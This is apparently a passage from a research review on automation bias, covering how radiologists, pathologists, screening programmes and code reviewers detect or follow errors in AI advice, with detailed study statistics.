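The increases in sensitivity and specificity could each be due to chance, but the area under the curve clearly improved (p < 0.001). d′, calculated with the usual formula, rose from about 2.1 to 2.5, whereas it had barely changed with CAD.

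The radiologists looked longer at the cancers and covered less of the rest of the breast. Gommers suggested in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low AI scores probably reassured them and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. This is a sensible way to save effort when the score is right, but the same reassurance could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer that the AI has missed.

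Gommers considers the risk fairly low because studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. But an AI that reads as well as a radiologist still misses some cancers, since the radiologists in this experiment missed 18% of them without AI. The safety of the combination depends on how many of the AI's misses the radiologist still finds, which overall accuracy does not measure.

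AI does not always narrow a reader's search. On chest X-rays with a correct box, the three radiologists studied by Matsumoto and colleagues reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also covered more of the lungs and took almost 5 seconds longer. They might have searched more widely because they knew the boxes were often wrong. The type of image could also explain the difference, as could the order of the sessions, since all three radiologists read with boxes first.

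### Reading first and then seeing the advice

A 2026 study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, gives reason to doubt that it is enough for people to form their own opinion before they look at the AI's, as is commonly recommended. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked alone the first time, with the AI's recommended category the second time, and with the category and a heatmap the third. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

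The radiologists saw some recommendations before making any decision and others only after a first decision. When a wrong recommendation came first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came after their first decision, they switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

The difference is only four readings. Even if the readings were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 percentage points in favour of seeing the advice first to 12 points in favour of reading first. So reading first may have a moderate benefit that a study of six radiologists was too small to detect.

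The two percentages also measure different things. Some of the 65 radiologists' answers that matched the wrong advice would have been wrong anyway, while the 61 reversals include only correct answers that a radiologist gave up. Working alone, the radiologists were right on about 86% of the mammograms with unaltered advice. If their first answers were right equally often on the mammograms with altered advice, they started with about 155 correct answers out of 180 and gave up nearly 40% of them.

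Reading the case before seeing the AI's advice therefore seems to offer little protection if the reader can still change the answer freely. But it leaves a record of the reader's original answer, so someone can later check whether the changes were mostly improvements or mostly mistakes. Forbidding changes would be unwise because it would block corrections prompted by good advice.

### How far people move towards a number

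Rosbach and colleagues studied anchoring in pathology. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

A common way to measure the influence of advice on a number is

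weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, which means many people give good advice too little weight. General practitioners who received an AI's estimates of cancer risk gave them a weight of about 0.54.

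In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. This need not be a bias, because averaging two equally accurate estimates with independent errors reduces the typical error by about 30%. The experts became more accurate overall with AI. But equal weighting does harm on images where the AI's estimate is badly wrong, and experts who cannot recognise those images cannot give the AI less weight on them.

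The experts also had to work faster on half of the images. Under time pressure, they relied more on the AI. They were no more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

The researchers counted these reversals using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum needed for one kind of genetic test. In about 7% of estimates with AI, an expert who had earlier been on the correct side of the cut-off moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those made with good advice, so it is not directly comparable with the 34% in Pesapane's study. Pesapane's 61 reversals are about 10% of all the readings in which advice came second, which is close to the 7% found here.

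Some of the pathologists' reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often disagree with their own earlier answers, as reader N did with his tuberculosis films in the 1940s. Measuring the AI's effect would require a comparison group that made both estimates without AI.

### Do explanations help?

In Pesapane's study, heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, cut two kinds of error by about half. With a heatmap, the radiologists followed wrong advice that came first in 17.8% of cases instead of 36.1%, and abandoned a correct answer in 17.2% instead of 33.9%.

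The benefit is likely to be smaller in practice. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last phase, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and might already have become suspicious of the AI. The effect was also weaker in the researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for other factors, than in the raw counts. The model's odds ratio of 0.56 for advice that came first would correspond to a fall from 36% to about 24%.

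More importantly, the errors were artificial. The researchers changed the AI's category but apparently kept the heatmaps from the unaltered model, so a mismatch between the two could have exposed the change. When a real AI makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation as the answer, so the two may match.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased AI model. The imaginary system that Dratsch and colleagues tested also displayed a heatmap, pictured in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but the radiologists still followed much of its wrong advice.

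Explanations may mainly make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports a chest X-ray experiment that compared two types of explanation. A local explanation points to the relevant part of the patient's own image, while a global one shows typical images of the suspected disease. The advice came from a simulated AI tool, according to RSNA.

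| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors who saw local explanations followed the advice more often and spent less time considering it. This raised their accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, although that drop could be due to chance. On these figures, local explanations give higher overall accuracy if more than a quarter of the advice is correct, but they do so by getting doctors to use good advice, not by protecting them from bad advice.

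Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the AI has produced its answer, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. A person reviewing AI-written text should be similarly careful with the reasons the AI gives for a claim. A reason that points to a particular passage in a source is useful if the reviewer reads the passage. If the reviewer only finds the reason plausible, it may just make a wrong claim easier to accept.

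### Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months and the very experienced ones for almost 11 years. When the AI's advice was wrong, 46% of the very experienced group's ratings were correct, compared with 20% of the inexperienced group's. When the advice was correct, the very experienced group reached 82%. The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

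Confidence may be part of the reason. On scales from 0 to 10, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median of nine and their own ability to rate mammograms a median of two. Someone who holds those views should usually follow the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists relied less on AI if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. But greater confidence in the answers they gave with AI was associated with more reliance on it, so a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is not good evidence that they checked it independently.

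How much experience protects readers is uncertain because the groups were small. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice that came first in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, but each group had only two radiologists and the gap was seven readings out of 60. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment with written breast-imaging cases and only 20 participants, found a much larger difference, with an odds ratio of 0.09 in favour of more advanced trainees. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the readers whose sensitivity fell by 32 points had a median of 14 years' experience, although they were not used to working with AI.

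One drawback of keeping AI away from beginners is that they may gain the most from it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. Because beginners can also be harmed most by wrong advice, whether AI helps them overall depends on how often it is right.

Teaching people about AI is another possible safeguard, but the evidence is thin. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare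 them with.

The problem may also arise with human advice. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote something may therefore help less than giving them a practical way to test it.

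## Sharing cases with AI or dividing them, 2021–2026

Experiments that focus on wrong advice don't show what happens over an ordinary mix of cases, or whether people and AI should judge the same cases. People and AI can share a case, with the person seeing the AI's answer before the final decision, or divide the cases, with the AI deciding some alone and people deciding the rest.

### A better AI that brought no average gain

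In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Each X-ray came with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in the heart and central chest. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

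The AI, an academic system from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85, and the researchers calculated that ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would raise this to 0.88. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI than without it. The AI did influence their estimates, as the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but only the clinical history reduced their average error, by 4%.

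Average accuracy barely changed because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was near the middle of the scale. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was there. Giving good advice too little weight would have limited the radiologists' gains but not made them less accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for a second mistake.

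### Counting the same shadow twice

They described how a radiologist combines the two opinions with a rule about odds. (A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1.) The rule is

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is how many times more often the AI gives a particular prediction when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. The values b and d are how much weight the radiologist gives to the AI evidence and to their own reading, respectively. An ideal reader sets both to 1, but counts only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows.

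Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and the AI also favours disease by 4 to 1. If the AI relied on the same shadow and added no new information, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who treats the AI's output as independent evidence multiplies the two and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, which is correct only if the AI detected something separate.

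The radiologists' answers best fitted a version of the rule in which they treated the AI as independent. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, so they also gave the AI much too little weight. With those weights, the radiologist in the example ends at odds of about 4.9 to 1 in either situation.

| What the AI relied on | Ideal reader | Reader who multiplies the odds | Reader with the estimated weights |
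|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 80% | 94% | 83% |
| Something separate | 94% | 94% | 83% |

In this example, the two mistakes nearly cancel out when the evidence is shared, but the reader loses most of the benefit when the evidence is new.

Treating the AI as independent can also lead a reader to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for disease, because it is well above 10%. But if a radiologist has looked at the same shadow and thinks disease is 60% likely, the AI's 30% may well be a reason for doubt. With the estimated weights, this radiologist instead moves up to 67%. Similarly, in the real data, the radiologists' average probability rose when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reader's would have fallen.

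Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' readings by what the double-counting model predicted for each. In the 25% where the model predicted that AI would help, AI reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 52% where it made no firm prediction, the error rose by 0.032 with AI. In the 23% where it predicted that radiologists would move the wrong way, the error rose by 0.042. Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost zero.

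The reference standard is a weakness, because the five specialists may have been wrong. The results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer, but those definitions all rest on radiologists' opinions too. The participants had also seen only 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started, and with more experience they might learn when to trust it.

A reviewer of AI-written text can easily count the same evidence twice. If an AI concludes from one paragraph in a contract that a clause is unenforceable, and the reviewer reads the same paragraph and agrees, the reviewer's agreement adds less support than it seems to.

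### Underweighting the AI and still following its mistakes

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, yet readers in the experiments by Dratsch, Taib and Pesapane often followed wrong advice. The two results are compatible because the weight of 0.26 is an average over all cases, most of which an accurate AI gets right, while the other experiments measured what readers did on cases that the AI got wrong.

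The same rule shows how both can be true of one person. A radiologist looks at the X-ray of a healthy patient and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 2, or 33%. The AI makes a confident mistake that looks like evidence of 50 to 1 for disease. With the estimated weights, the final odds are

50^0.26 × 0.5^0.88 ≈ 1.5 to 1,

or 60%, so the radiologist gives up a correct answer. A reader who gave the AI full weight would have gone to 25 to 1. Telling radiologists to trust the AI less would prevent some of these reversals, but it would also cost them correct advice that they already use too little.

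Radiologists differ considerably in how they weigh the AI, and 48% of those in the experiment improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and others, which found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicts who will benefit. An employer who gave AI only to beginners, or only to the weakest readers, would therefore have little assurance of choosing the radiologists it would help. Another reanalysis, by Daniel Martin in 2026, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

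The failure to beat the AI also occurs outside radiology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and teams did relatively better at creating things. Checking an AI's output is mostly a decision-making task, even when the output is creative.

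### Giving each case to one or the other

If radiologists are so bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's, it may be better not to ask them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether it should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They put the cost of a reading at $10 and treated a false positive as half as bad as a missed abnormality.

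For abnormalities in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss grows, radiologists should take over the cases on which the AI is unsure, up to about half of all cases. They do best on most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. On the other half, where the AI is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its answer. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of every $10 spent on reading. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they would share most cases with the AI whenever a miss was expensive.

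There are good reasons not to adopt this plan as it stands. The plan covers one abnormality at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many, and somebody still has to look for a broken rib after the AI has ruled out pneumonia. Radiologists who receive only the cases the AI is unsure about will realise this, and may read them differently. Nobody checks the cases the AI is confident about, so its errors there go uncorrected. The argument for accepting these errors is that radiologists made more errors on the same cases overall, but it holds only while the AI's confidence stays reliable.

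The exact split also depends on the AI system used, which dates from 2019. A better AI would presumably be confident more often and leave less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion extends to generative AI. One obstacle is that a team dividing AI-written reports this way would first need a score that reliably separates good reports from bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues had an AI that gave a probability, which they could compare with the right answer over many cases.

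### Four ways to put AI into breast screening

Screening programmes have tested both sharing and dividing cases on a much larger scale. Most already used two readers, so they tested whether AI could take over some of the second reader's work.

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the strongest test, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

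*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. For the most suspicious, it showed nothing until a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, and then displayed a warning to reconsider.

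*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, which used AI as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a joint discussion. The researchers could then work out what one radiologist and the AI would have found without the second radiologist.

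The fourth study took place after the fact. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader's old decisions with an AI's for 45,602 women screened in London. They then asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate every case that needed it. The arbitrators could see the AI's marks. Google made the AI, and some of the paper's authors work there. (Employees of the company that made the German system likewise helped to write the PRAIM paper.)

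| | Initial reading | When radiologists see the AI's answer | Cancers found, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without | Reading work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, or two for the highest score | While reading | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 | 2.1% and 1.9% | 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | "Normal" labels before reading, warnings after a decision | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 | 3.7% and 3.8% | Not compared |
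| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist and AI | After the initial reading | 4% more with AI | 4% fewer with AI | Half as many initial readings |
| Warren and colleagues | One human reader and AI | At arbitration | 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000 | 3.9% and 4.2% | About 40% less reading time |

The savings depend partly on what happens after the first reading. In London, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at one that already arbitrated every recall. The 40% estimate assumes an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading and allows for the 9% of women whose images the AI could not process. In MASAI, the AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings and only 65 more joint discussions, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*.

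### Finding more cancers and missing fewer

As with double reading, the best sign that the extra cancers matter is a fall in interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screen. In MASAI, there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). This meets the trial's main aim of ruling out a large increase, but does not establish a fall. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48).

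Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, which is 76 more, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The women were randomly assigned, so each group should have had roughly the same number with cancer. Many of the other 65 or so extra cancers were probably of the kind that the control group's next screens would find, and some may never have caused symptoms. The higher sensitivity therefore comes more from extra cancers found at screening than from fewer interval cancers. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or the detection of harmless cancers.

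The same doubt applies more strongly to the German results. More than half of the extra cancers there were ductal carcinoma in situ, the early form, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers.

PRAIM was also not randomized. Radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some used it for the easy cases and switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically and got similar results from several methods, but the adjusted figures are weaker evidence than those from a randomized trial.

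When MASAI's final figures appeared, it was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography with results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. A randomised trial of AI in lung CT followed in June 2026. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports that radiologists detected nodules at a rate of 52.9% with AI and 32.6% without. Radiologists using AI also recommended more follow-up scans, but doctors diagnosed no lung cancer in either group during the reported follow-up. A higher detection rate does not necessarily benefit patients.

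### A warning after the decision

The German software required radiologists to decide before seeing the machine's decision, an order that CAD's instructions had only recommended. It showed a warning for 2,233 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted the warning for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist reading the same images might have flagged some of them.

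The "normal" labels raise the opposite worry, because radiologists saw them before reading. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on labelled mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. They still sent 8,032 labelled cases to a joint discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. About one in 95 of these recalls found a cancer, compared with more than one in three recalls that followed a warning.

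A comparison with the control group gives a rough idea of whether the labels made radiologists careless. Without the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. With it, they found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. Automation bias would produce such a gap, but so could chance or the way radiologists chose their cases. Radiologists using the software also recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest that the labels made them less careful.

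Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the mammograms labelled normal, human reading would fall by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the programme would still find 17% more cancers than without AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar division of cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Both estimates count only cancers that people had found. Any that the AI and the radiologists both missed would appear later, with or without the change.

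### Correct flags that people dismissed

In ScreenTrustCAD's joint discussions, radiologists were much more sceptical of the AI than of one another, according to figures in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
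| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Of every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, radiologists recalled 46 women and found about 10 cancers. Of every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, they recalled 142 and found about five. They seem to have needed stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags than on a colleague's. They may still have caught nearly all the cancers among the AI's flags, which the researchers planned to check by following the dismissed women for longer.

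The London study already had 39 months of follow-up. The arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next screen, and 52 were found at the next screen. Arbitration removed nearly all of the earlier detection the AI could have offered. One reader and the AI together had flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared later, but only 8–9% were still flagged after arbitration, not much more than the 6% flagged after two human readers and arbitration.

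The arbitrators were not careless. They also correctly dismissed the AI's flags for 2,307 of 3,124 healthy women (74%). Recalling every woman they dismissed would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each one with cancer, slightly more than for the radiographers' flags that Dutch radiologists rejected. Of the 84 dismissed cancers whose location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, so recalling those women might not have found the cancer.

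Still, the figures suggest that the arbitrators could hardly tell the AI's early catches from its false alarms. By itself, the AI had flagged about 105 of the women whose cancers appeared later. The arbitrators dismissed 80 of those flags, or 76%, almost the same share as for healthy women. They were much better at confirming cancers that the original readers had found, of which they dismissed only about 4%.

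Earlier mammograms influenced many of these decisions. Three-quarters of the 93 women had previous images, compared with half of all cases arbitrated with AI, and the arbitrators often said that the old images had changed their minds. The AI did not use earlier images. An area that has looked the same for years is usually harmless, so the readers had a sensible reason for some decisions that turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations and confidence scores might help.

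Explanations may not be enough when the image shows nothing a person can recognise. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* reviewed 120 Norwegian interval cancers to which the AI had given its highest score at the earlier screen. The AI had marked the right place in 78% of them. But in 31% of the 120, the mark was right and reviewers who knew about the cancer still judged the earlier mammogram normal. Warnings like these, which experts cannot confirm even in hindsight, will be hard to act on.

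People do act on some AI flags. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, AI read the mammograms of 28,811 women after two people had read them. People then reviewed the mammograms it flagged and recalled 70 more women, 24 of whom (about a third) had cancer.

A team that lets people overrule an AI checker of code or text can use the London method by recording the dismissed warnings and later checking bug reports or complaints to see how many were right. If reviewers dismiss correct and false warnings at about the same rate, they need a better way to test the warnings.

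### What a workflow trial cannot separate

All of these studies compare one complete way of working with another, which is what a screening programme needs to choose between them. In MASAI, the version with AI did at least as well as two radiologists and required much less reading. But the result does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 85 of them. Radiologists might recall 76 of those 85 and four of the 15 that the AI missed, or they might recall 72 of the 85 and eight of the 15. Either way they recall 80 of the 100 women, which is about the sensitivity in MASAI, but in the second case they catch twice as many of the cancers that the AI missed. The large falls in detection that Taib and colleagues measured on cancers that the AI missed could therefore occur in a successful trial.

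Researchers would have to report the cancers with low AI scores separately, including those that appeared later, to tell the two apart. Norwegian data suggest how many there might be. The version of the software used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening there. Under MASAI's rule, detecting the other 13% would have depended on a single radiologist, who had an AI score suggesting lower risk. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5%, which would halve the number left to one radiologist. An update can therefore change how much a programme relies on its radiologists, and which errors they have to catch, even if the written procedure stays the same.

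## Reviewing AI-written text, code and agents' work, 2023–2026

An experiment with code measured how many of an AI's errors people caught, which the breast-screening trials did not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program directly instead of only suggesting changes. The researchers controlled which of the agent's solutions were wrong.

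### Code that passes its checks and is still wrong

Each participant received two correct solutions, two with a silent defect and two with a visible failure. Participants could not move on until a set of automatic checks passed. The correct and silently defective solutions passed, while the visible failures did not, and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

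In one task, the program had to total each member's charges, but the silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

Participants noticed the silent defect in 32 of 71 tasks (45%) and fixed it in 28 (39%). There is no comparable rate for visible failures, but they were hard to overlook when the task could not continue until the checks passed. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The 39% average therefore depends on which six defects the researchers chose, much as a radiologist's miss rate depends on the cases in the test.

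Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

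The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern resembles the mammography experiments, in which experience reduced the effect of wrong advice without removing it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

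### Most participants tested the wrong thing

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect, using their messages to the agent, the tests they ran and their edits.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
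| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. Radiologists reading chest X-rays, by contrast, look at about 70% of the nodules they miss. The comparison is imperfect, because some participants may have looked at the faulty line of code without recognizing the defect. The researchers tracked overall eye movement but did not measure whether anyone looked at that line. Participants who fixed a defect made fewer fixations per minute than those who missed one (147 against 167), but the difference reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Pauses, which participants may have spent reading or thinking, were a better sign of success. Participants spent 62% of the time without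 typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it.

Once participants had evidence of the defect, they usually understood it (30 of 35 tasks). This is an advantage over radiology, where experts often remain unconvinced that a cancer is there even after someone points to it, because a faint shadow leaves much more room for judgement than a total that should be zero and isn't.

But someone has to think of the right test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried an input that did, and found the defect. Others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. An agent that missed a requirement in the code may well miss it again in the tests, just as a second reader tends to miss the cases the first reader missed.

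A passed check could reassure a code reviewer in the same way that an AI that marks nothing on a mammogram could reassure a radiologist. One participant in the coding experiment described assuming that the code was correct because the checks had passed. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, detection was much lower when there was no correct mark, but search hardly changed. The coding experiment cannot show whether passed checks had a similar effect, because nobody reviewed the same code without them.

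### Suspicion after a failure

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing the results of those solutions, they fixed 51% in the last three. They did not make extra checks more often, but more of the checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. They may also have become more suspicious. One participant said that failing a task had made them think there might be a trap. The paper does not report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, so the effect of better judgement cannot be separated from that of greater suspicion.

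Visible failures seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's attention, but they treat this as tentative because the second group had only six people. Fading attention also cannot explain the whole drop. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the benefit had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not 9%. Harder tasks or chance probably account for some of the difference, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task.

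One in three solutions had a silent defect, probably far more than a good agent would produce on tasks this short. Reviewers at work might catch a smaller share of defects, because people tend to miss more of them when they are rare (the prevalence effect). But they have more at stake, so they might try harder. One participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks did not matter.

### Doctors who consult a language model

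Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gained nothing on average from an AI that was better than most of them. A randomised trial with written cases, described by Sánchez, had a similar result. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

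The trial did not establish why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The result does not hold for every use of language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks.

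The trial of 44 AI-trained doctors comes closer to testing whether people catch a model's mistakes. Doctors who received advice with planted errors reasoned worse than those who received the model's unaltered advice, even though they were free not to consult the model. Because both groups received advice, the trial doesn't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment that addresses this question, in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses to below baseline.

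### Editing a draft report

AI-drafted radiology reports are the closest link between the older research and the review of AI-written text. The software writes a full report from the image, and the radiologist corrects and signs it. These drafts are now about as good as radiologists' reports by some measures. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The reviewers identified missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of the AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of the radiologists' reports.

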